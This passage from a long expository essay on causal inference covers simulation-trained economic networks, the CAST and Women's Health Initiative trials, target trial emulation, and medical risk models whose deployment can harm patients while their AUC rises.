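The failures are severe in the first four rows and mild in the rest. Xu attributes the difference to how far each policy moves the economy from the conditions in the training data. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, far outside the training data, while the new interest-rate rules mostly keep the economy within the range of that data. Several substantial changes to monetary rules therefore caused little error, which gives Sims's defence some support. The results also suggest that the largest errors came mainly from moving into unfamiliar conditions, and less from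 people responding differently in familiar ones, which was Lucas's main concern.

Training on the wider simulations cut the errors in the first four rows by factors of roughly 10 to 670 without using more data. But those simulations covered the range of policies used in the tests, so the result does not show that the networks could work out the effects of a policy unlike those seen in training. Xu has not yet tested the networks on a policy withheld from training, or compared the simulations with varied data from a source that uses no economic theory.

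Other results were clearly negative. A simplified, linear version of the basic economic model did worse than the simple neural network under large shocks, with an error of about 0.80. Adding some of the economic model's equations to the network's training as a penalty did not help, because those equations left out how people plan over time. In the firm-entry economy, wider training made every system worse under large shocks, and one transformer's error rose from 3.2 to 10.6. In the largest economy, wider training also made all three sequence networks worse under the new interest-rate rule.

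In all these tests, the correct answer comes from an economic model. If real households and firms behave differently from those in the model, a network trained on its simulations can make confident but wrong predictions, particularly about policies no government has tried, where there are no data to reveal the mistake.

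## Heart drugs and hormone therapy prescribed on the strength of correlations

Doctors can test a treatment by assigning it at random and counting who survives, but nobody can rerun the 1970s under a different inflation policy. Two large randomized trials tested treatments that doctors already prescribed widely on the strength of real correlations. The investigators stopped both trials early because the treatments were doing harm.

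### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Earlier studies found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this held regardless of how well the heart pumped, and that counting the beats improved forecasts based on age and pumping function.

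The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Their makers marketed them vigorously, and by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, though not all for extra beats after a heart attack. Nobody had yet shown whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, reduced deaths, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the study, notes that nobody knew whether suppressing the beats was the reason.

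In 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75%. The trial then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling them which.

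This made the test favourable to the treatment, because the drug had already improved the marker in everyone who entered the comparison. By the end of March 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs in April.

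The final count, which the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reproduces, covers an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part of the trial in 1991, also because of excess deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that these occurred in the first two weeks of treatment.

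Doctors would have struggled to notice any of this in their own practice. Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry lists 27 clinical centres, so an average centre would have seen about two deaths on the drugs and one on placebo. Outside a trial, doctors don't even have a placebo group for comparison. If patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress also tend to have healthier hearts, they will do fairly well after treatment, and their doctors may credit the drug.

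### How a marker can mislead

Doctors were using the extra beats as a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. A simple causal diagram shows how this can go wrong:

- heart damage → extra beats
- heart damage → death
- drug → extra beats
- drug → death
- extra beats → death (uncertain)

Suppose that half of patients have severe heart damage, with a 10% risk of death, and half have mild damage, with a 2% risk. Frequent extra beats occur in 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, but do no harm themselves. The death rate is then 8.4% among patients with frequent extra beats and 3.6% among the rest, so frequent extra beats are a good predictor of death.

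Suppose the patients with extra beats now take a drug that abolishes the beats but adds three percentage points to each patient's risk of death. A risk model that relies on the marker will lower its estimate for these patients from 8.4% to 3.6%, although their true risk has risen to 11.4%. The drug does not repair the heart damage, so the absence of extra beats no longer indicates whether the heart is damaged.

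The extra beats might also cause some deaths. If they account for two percentage points of the 8.4% risk of death, abolishing them lowers the risk to 6.4%, but the drug's other effects raise it to 9.4%. A drug's total effect is its effect through the marker plus its effect by every other route, and the correlation between the marker and death measures neither. The front-door formula doesn't apply here, because the drug can also affect the risk of death by other routes and heart damage influences both the marker and death.

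CAST measured only the drugs' total effect, so it could not show whether the extra beats were harmless or whether the drugs' other effects outweighed a real benefit from suppressing them. The final report described the mechanism as unknown. New heart attacks were about as common in both groups, but 11 patients on the drugs died of a heart attack with shock, compared with three on placebo. The drugs may therefore have made a new heart attack more dangerous without making one more likely. Maloney mentions that such drugs may make the heart more prone to a lethal rhythm when its blood supply fails. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply.

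An abnormal rhythm could still help doctors decide whom to treat. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reports a trial of 196 patients with a previous heart attack, a weakened heart and short runs of rapid beats. About 30% of such patients die within two years. Those in the trial lived longer with an implanted device that shocks the heart out of a lethal rhythm. The device did not work by suppressing the short runs of rapid beats that had helped identify these patients as being in danger.

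Doctors can also apply a trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified a strong warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning to other heart conditions. Treatment has also changed since CAST, in which only 19% of patients had had a blocked artery reopened with a catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery. Applying the result to today's patients means assuming that the drugs would affect them in the same way.

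### Hormones and heart disease

Doctors originally prescribed hormone therapy to relieve symptoms of menopause such as hot flushes. Researchers later noticed that women who took it had less heart disease. Much of the evidence came from cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time without assigning treatment. One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study, which sent American nurses a questionnaire about their health and habits every two years. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, Grodstein and colleagues followed 70,533 of these nurses who were past menopause and had no known history of cardiovascular disease.

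Taken together, the observational studies suggested that hormone users had a 40 to 50% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Trials had also shown that hormones improved cholesterol levels, and animal experiments suggested a benefit for the heart. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) set out to test whether the hormones themselves protected the heart.

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, with an average age of 63. The investigators randomly assigned each woman to take a daily tablet of either oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. They planned to follow the women for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, when the figures for breast cancer crossed a limit set in advance and a combined index of serious events also pointed to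 harm.

The hazard ratios below compare the rates of each event in the two groups, so 1.29 means a rate 29% higher on hormones.

| Outcome | Women affected, hormones / placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Interval adjusted for repeated testing | Yearly cases per 10,000 women, hormones / placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 / 122 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 0.85–1.97 | 37 / 30 |
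| Stroke | 127 / 85 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 0.86–2.31 | 29 / 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 / 31 | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 0.99–4.56 | 16 / 8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 / 124 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 0.83–1.92 | 38 / 30 |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 / 67 | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 0.32–1.24 | 10 / 16 |
| Hip fracture | 44 / 62 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 0.33–1.33 | 10 / 15 |
| Death from any cause | 231 / 218 | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | 0.70–1.37 | 52 / 53 |

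The added risk to any one woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, along with six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. But most of these women were healthy, and a treatment meant to prevent disease in healthy people needs to do more good than harm.

The strength of the trial's evidence for harm to the heart depends on which confidence interval one uses. The adjusted intervals, which account for the investigators examining several outcomes many times, all include 1, meaning no effect. But the adjusted interval for heart disease excludes any reduction in risk greater than 15%. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that this regimen failed to give the expected protection than that it caused heart disease.

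The trial also showed that surrogate markers can mislead. After a year, LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) had fallen by 12.7% relative to placebo, and HDL cholesterol had risen by 7.3%. Both changes normally go with less heart disease. Triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, and systolic blood pressure rose slightly, but the drug could also have acted in ways that none of these measurements captured.

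### Why the cohorts and the trial disagreed

Confounding is an obvious possible explanation, because women who choose hormone therapy may be healthier or take better care of themselves than women who don't. *An Analytic Framework for Aligning Observational and Randomized Trial Data* (Toh and Manson, 2012) sets out three further explanations.

The women in the cohorts had mostly taken oestrogen alone, while those in the trial took it with progestin. A parallel WHI trial found that oestrogen alone neither increased nor decreased heart disease after an average of 6.8 years. The difference in drugs might therefore explain some of the harm, but not why the large benefit suggested by the cohorts failed to appear.

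The effect may also depend on when a woman starts hormone therapy. Under the "timing hypothesis", oestrogen slows the early stages of artery disease but can trigger a heart attack if the arteries already contain advanced deposits. Women in the cohorts usually started around menopause, whereas many in the trial started a decade or more later.

Finally, the trial and the cohort studies made different comparisons. The trial compared women who started hormones with women who didn't, and counted all events from then on. Most cohort studies compared current users with non-users. If a woman started hormones, had a heart attack a few months later and stopped taking them before her next questionnaire, researchers might miss her case or count her as a non-user. The remaining current users were women who had got through the early period safely.

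In the trial's first year, 43 women on hormones developed heart disease, compared with 23 on placebo. Over the whole follow-up, the rate on hormones was about 1.26 times the rate on placebo before statistical adjustment. Leaving out the first year lowers that ratio to 1.14, so a study that missed the early cases would miss nearly half the excess.

### Re-analysing the nurses as a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed data from the Nurses' Health Study to estimate the effect the trial had measured, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. Researchers using this approach, now called target trial emulation, first describe the randomized trial they would like to run, including who can take part, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts. They then copy that design as closely as the observational data allow.

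Hernán and colleagues treated the cohort as a series of small trials. In each, they divided eligible women into those who had just started oestrogen and progestin and those who had not. They followed both groups and kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped the hormones, as the WHI analysis had done. A woman who had not started could enter the next trial. The researchers then combined the results, though they still had to adjust for confounders.

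Toh and Manson put the hazard ratios for heart disease from the two studies side by side:

| | WHI trial | Nurses' Health Study, re-analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole follow-up | 1.23 (0.99–1.52) | 0.99 (0.80–1.22) |
| First two years | 1.55 (1.09–2.20) | 1.43 (0.92–2.23) |
| After two years | 1.07 (0.81–1.40) | 0.91 (0.72–1.16) |
| Started within ten years of menopause | 0.89 (0.55–1.46) | 0.88 (0.63–1.21) |
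| Started later | 1.44 (1.10–1.87) | 1.13 (0.85–1.49) |

The nurses' data now show an early rise in risk much like the trial's, instead of the 40 to 50% reduction. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement. Much of the original error therefore seems to have come from asking the wrong question of the data, not only from unmeasured differences between users and non-users.

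However, the intervals are wide enough that the two studies could still disagree considerably, and the researchers already knew the trial's result when they chose their design. The re-analysis would also have led to slightly different advice if it had come first, because its overall ratio of 0.99 suggests that hormones have no effect on the heart on average, while the trial's estimate suggests harm.

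### Age, timing and the current US labels

Later analyses have not settled the timing hypothesis. When researchers group the women in the WHI trial by years since menopause, those who started therapy soon after menopause do better, as the table shows. This pattern disappears when researchers group the women by age instead, with hazard ratios of 1.30 (0.79–2.15) for women in their fifties and 1.21 (0.95–1.54) for older women. Toh and Manson consider the hypothesis biologically plausible and note that the trial of oestrogen alone supports it more strongly, but they say it is still debated.

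On 10 November 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would begin removing statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the change covers more than 20 products. The new labels recommend starting whole-body hormone therapy within ten years of menopause or before the age of 60. Whole-body products that contain only oestrogen keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining.

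HHS pointed out that the women in the WHI trial were 63 on average and took a formulation that is no longer common. It also stated that hormones may cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%, which is close to the figure from the old cohort studies. The WHI result for women within ten years of menopause is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in coronary heart disease to a 46% increase, so it neither confirms nor rules out a benefit of nearly that size.

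The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026. It approved three more on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere on these labels. The agency did not convene an advisory committee for the October changes. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make potential harms less visible.

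Hormones are still not approved for preventing heart disease. The FDA has approved them for relieving moderate to severe hot flushes and vaginal symptoms, and for preventing bone loss. Ungar (2026), in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, reports a growing consensus that doctors should treat such symptoms. A woman with severe hot flushes can expect a direct benefit to weigh against the risks, unlike a healthy woman who takes hormones only to protect her heart.

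### How often observational studies agree with trials

Doctors remember these two cases because the results were surprising, which makes them a poor guide to how often observational evidence fails. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in summaries of papers from the Nurses' Health Study alone. Hormone therapy may be an unusually hard case. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* suggests that women's choices about it depend heavily on ideas about youth and femininity, which may be linked to health in ways that researchers rarely measure. Some of the observational studies of hormone therapy found no reduction in heart disease.

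Broader comparisons are more reassuring. A 2014 Cochrane review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues combined earlier comparisons of observational studies and randomized trials across many treatments. The ratio between the two kinds of estimate averaged 1.08, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.22. Estimates from observational studies were therefore close to those from trials on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

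The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its main results in 2023, used target trial emulation to imitate 32 drug trials with US insurance records. The correlation between the effects estimated from the records and those found in the trials was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, although they separated out these trials after the main analysis. These were careful studies of questions that suited the data, so an ordinary comparison of users with non-users would probably match trial results less closely.

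The rate of agreement also depends on what counts as agreement. Tai and colleagues required the two effect sizes to be within 0.15 of each other. By that standard, the WHI trial and the re-analysed nurses' study disagree about heart disease, because their effect sizes, 1.23 and 0.99, are 0.24 apart. But by a conventional statistical test, they do not differ significantly (p = 0.15). A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the hormones might reasonably care more about whether the two studies would lead to the same decision.

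## Medical risk models used to decide who is treated

CAST and the WHI trial each tested whether a treatment helps. Hospitals must also decide who should receive treatments that do help, often with a risk model, which estimates each patient's chance of an outcome such as death. The model learns from patients whom doctors were already treating. If a group's recorded risk is low because its members received good care, a hospital that uses the prediction to ration that care may raise the risk again.

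### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, where care was cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. The researchers built the models from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

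All eight models predicted these deaths well. Among the 30% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% died, and the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

One of the eight methods produced rules that a doctor could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example that classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a more surprising rule from the same project, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

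The rule matched the data because, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal this danger, because those patients had received the same kind of care.

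The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have removed the asthma variable or retrained the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example among pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a visible weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

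This choice reduced accuracy somewhat. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports a larger gap in a second dataset of 2,287 patients. The best network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, although the models were predicting a broader outcome that included severe complications and some intensive-care admissions. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 with half as much training data, so part of the gap may come from how it selected its variables.

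By 2015 the trade-off between accuracy and readability had become much smaller. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the original data, one that adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are less readable. The researchers could see in the model that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. In an abstract for an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

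### Risk in hospital and risk at home

Every patient in the Pittsburgh researchers' first dataset had been in hospital, so the models could estimate only the risk of death with hospital care. To use the models to decide who could stay at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly, as did Ambrosino and colleagues. If intensive care explains the asthma pattern, the assumption fails for asthma patients.

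The low death rate could have other causes. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. Doctors may also admit asthma patients with milder pneumonia than they would accept in other people, which would lower the death rate among those admitted. An asthma patient at home could be in serious danger if intensive care explains the low death rate, but the danger would be smaller if milder illness explains it. Hospital records alone cannot show which explanation is right, so anyone who corrects the asthma weight by hand needs medical knowledge to choose the new value.

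An insurer needs only P(death | asthma) under usual care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma needs to compare P(death | asthma, do(hospital)) with P(death | asthma, do(home)).

The second dataset included people treated at home, but this did not fully solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues' best network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, while doctors had treated 280 at home. Five of the 394 had a dire outcome (1.3%), as did five of the 280 (1.8%). The potential savings were large, since hospital care cost about $7,500 per patient and home care at most $421. But at least 114 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so the 1.3% rate reflects a mix of home and hospital care and could understate the risk of treating all 394 at home.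 The researchers called the analysis preliminary.

### A harmful model that looks better after deployment

If hospitals had sent asthma patients home and many had died, the model's AUC would probably have fallen, because patients it rated as low-risk would have died. A hospital that monitored the model might have noticed the drop. Other mistakes make a model's measured performance look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues analyse these in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (*Patterns*, April 2025; preprint 2023).

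The paper's main example is a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage disease because the treatment has side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients benefit most from it.

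A hypothetical example shows what happens to the AUC. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has been treating them all. With treatment, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months. Without treatment, 68% and 30% would survive. The model correctly learns the 70% and 50% survival rates, and the centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

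| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated | Only fast tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Share of survivors who had slow tumours | 58.3% | 70% | 57.6% |
| Share of deaths that were in the fast group | 62.5% | 70% | 61.0% |
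| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

In an appendix to the preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) show that when a model gives only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of two shares. In this example, they are the share of survivors for whom the model predicted the higher chance of survival and the share of deaths for which it predicted the lower one. Both shares rise when the centre stops treating fast tumours, so the AUC rises and the model better identifies who will survive, even though twenty more people die.

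Choosing patients by how much they benefit instead of by their risk would mean treating only the fast tumours. This would also halve the number of treatments, and it would lead to two extra deaths instead of twenty, but the AUC would fall to 0.59. Someone who compared the three policies by AUC would pick the worst one.

Retraining the model on the new records would make matters worse. It would learn that 30% of patients with fast tumours survive, and the records would not show that half of such patients used to survive. Its predictions would then match the outcomes exactly, its AUC would still be 0.70, and the case for withholding radiotherapy from these patients would look stronger than before.

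This example is hypothetical, but doctors do sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor predicted outcome from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical rule for venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under the rule, hospitals do not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts some stem-cell transplant recipients in this group. Their survival might then worsen because they never receive ECMO, and hospitals would not find out if the technology improved enough to help them.

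Acting on a prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was right, even when doing so does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases in which acting on a prediction changes only how the predicted outcome happens. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile, the patient might have died even with treatment, but the death does not show whether the doctors were right.

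### When a rising AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two parts of "harmful self-fulfilling prophecy" separately. A model, together with a threshold for treatment, is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It is harmful to a group of patients if their outcomes are worse when the model and threshold decide treatment than they were under the old policy.

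Their theorem concerns a treatment that patients either receive or don't, an outcome Y that either happens or doesn't, and a single feature X with two values, such as slow or fast growth. It makes three assumptions:

- Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or treated no one.
- Under the new policy, doctors treat the group with the higher predicted chance of Y and not the other group.
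- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment can change under these assumptions. Suppose that treatment makes Y more likely in both groups. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with the lower chance of Y loses the treatment and its chance falls further. If they used to treat no one, the group with the higher chance gains the treatment and its chance rises further. The gap widens in both cases, so the model is self-fulfilling. If treatment makes Y less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls. (These results also require that Y is never certain or impossible in either group.)

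The policy does harm if it withdraws a treatment that helps the group whose care changes, or introduces one that hurts that group. These conditions imply that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC before deployment does not rule out harm.

Somebody who knows the old policy, and whether Y is a good or bad outcome, can therefore work out what a change in AUC means:

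| Who receives treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

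The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. If the treatment is hospital care, the asthma case fits the third row, because everyone in the first pneumonia dataset had received that care. Sending asthma patients home would have harmed them and lowered the AUC.

The last row covers most preventive medicine. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their outcomes become more like those of people at low risk, which lowers the model's AUC. A hospital that took the lower AUC as a sign of failure might withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

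The heart drugs tested in CAST belong in the same row, but they were harmful. In the invented figures for extra heartbeats, the risk of death without the drug was 8.4% for the half of patients with frequent extra beats and 3.6% for the rest. The drug raised the first figure to 11.4%. A model that ranked patients by their extra beats before treatment would have an AUC of 0.61 if no one took the drug and 0.64 if everyone with frequent extra beats took it.

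Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to test whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under unusual conditions. They found such models without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups, even when they included only treatments that help on average, as approved treatments generally do. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### Calibration before and after

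AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Calibration is a separate check that compares the predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of surviving will survive.

A calibration check would reveal the radiotherapy mistake, provided that nobody had retrained the model. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 30% now survive. The overall Brier score would not reveal it, at least with these numbers. It stays at 0.23 because a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies.

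Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more surprising result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. To see why, write π(x) = 1 if a policy treats patients with feature x and π(x) = 0 if it does not. The change in the outcome for these patients is then:

P_after(Y=1 | x) − P_before(Y=1 | x) = [π_after(x) − π_before(x)] × [P(Y=1 | x, do(treat)) − P(Y=1 | x, do(not treat))]

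For fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (50% − 30%), a fall of 20 percentage points. If the model's predictions are right both before and after deployment, the left-hand side must be zero, so at least one of the brackets on the right must be zero. This means either these patients' treatment has not changed or the treatment does not affect their outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays well calibrated after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This holds when the treatment is meant to change the outcome that the model predicts, but it goes too far when the treatment matters for other reasons. For example, the mortality model for hip and knee replacement could be used to withhold surgery from patients who will soon die of something else. Withholding surgery may not change when they die, so the model could stay well calibrated, but it would spare them a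 painful operation.

### How far these results extend

The calibration result is weaker for real risk models, because they use many features. With a single two-valued feature, everyone who receives the same prediction belongs to the same group, but a model with dozens of features can give quite different patients the same prediction of 30%. If a new policy helps half of these patients and harms the other half equally, the model stays calibrated even though many patients' outcomes have changed.

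The assumption about past treatment matters even more. Doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody, and if they have been treating some patients in each group, a new policy can change the care of both groups at once. If the cancer centre had been treating half of each group at random, overall survival would have been 54.5%, and treating only slow tumours would reduce it to 50%. If the treatment effects were swapped, radiotherapy would add 20 points to survival for slow tumours and 2 points for fast ones, with survival under treatment still 70% and 50%. Survival would again start at 54.5%, but the same policy would raise it to 59%. The AUC rises in both cases, so the centre cannot use it to tell whether survival rose or fell.

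Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these extensions to future work. They offer their table as a way to look for harm from models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper test, and advise against relying on it for new models. They note that US and European drug regulators seem to focus mostly on predictive performance in their monitoring plans. Tracking patients' outcomes directly would be better, but comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead if other aspects of care change at the same time.

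### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A more direct remedy is to build a model that estimates each patient's risk under each available treatment, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. A pneumonia patient would receive one estimate for hospital care and another for home care. Cooper and colleagues planned models of this kind in 1997. In the later study, however, the best network was trained to predict the place of care as an extra task and did not use it as an input, so it could not give separate risks for home and hospital.

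These models need better data than ordinary risk models. Researchers need either large randomized trials that recorded patients' characteristics in detail, or observational data with no important unmeasured confounders. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that a randomized trial of home and hospital care for pneumonia would have been unethical, because some severely ill patients would have been sent home. Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients may differ from the rest in ways that the records do not show, since their doctors presumably had reasons for treating them.

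In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the further difficulty that doctors often use the same model on the same person several times. Their example is preventing heart attacks and strokes. In ordinary risk models, taking blood-pressure drugs often appears to raise a person's risk, probably because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. A common solution is to replace the drug's estimated weight in the model with its true effect, taken for instance from randomized trials.

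Subtracting a drug's benefit from a patient's predicted risk works at the first visit, but at the second it can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a patient with a blood pressure of 140 has a ten-year risk of 15%, and a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points cuts that risk by a fifth, to 12%. The patient takes the drug and returns with a blood pressure of 130. The model then subtracts a fifth for the drug and roughly another fifth for the lower blood pressure, giving about 9.6% instead of 12%.

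One solution is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment, but this becomes unwieldy when many possible changes, from statins to diet, affect several risk factors at once. The researchers therefore propose a model with two components. The first is an ordinary predictive model, which can use any variable that improves the forecast. At the first visit, it estimates the patient's risk if current treatment continues. The second component adjusts that estimate for later changes in treatment or in risk factors such as blood pressure and weight, using only estimated effects that the researchers have reason to think are causal.

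They applied their models to the records of four million people in the UK. A version that forced causal effects into a single model had an average calibration error of about 0.005, and the two-component model reduced this to 0.001. Both errors are small, but they only measure agreement with observed risks. Such agreement does not by itself show that the model correctly predicts what would happen if a patient changed treatment.

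The model's predictions about treatment depend on its causal estimates and on an assumption about how treatments work. If two treatments lower blood pressure by the same amount, the model assumes that the reduction prevents the same number of heart attacks. A similar assumption failed in CAST, where drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients in some other way. The model can include such direct effects only if somebody already knows about them. It also relies on a correct causal diagram and on measurements from a patient's first visit, whenever that was.

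### Trials of deployment

Hospitals can also test the decision to use a model the way they test a drug. In a cluster randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics have access to the model and compare the outcomes of all their patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a model is safe to use. Such a trial also measures what doctors do with the predictions, which may include ignoring them.

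In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial of their pneumonia models that would randomize doctors rather than patients. This design avoids the ethical problem of randomizing patients, because every doctor can still admit anyone who seems too ill to go home. The researchers would have considered the model useful if doctors who had it treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as those of other doctors.

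Such trials need many doctors or clinics, and the results apply to one model used in one kind of practice. A retrained model may lead to different decisions and need another trial. The average result can also hide harm to a small group. If people with asthma made up 5% of patients and the model doubled their risk of death from 5% to 10%, the overall death rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, which a slight improvement among the other patients could cancel out. The researchers would find the problem only if they looked at asthma patients separately.

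## Choosing whom to help by predicted risk: schools and customer retention

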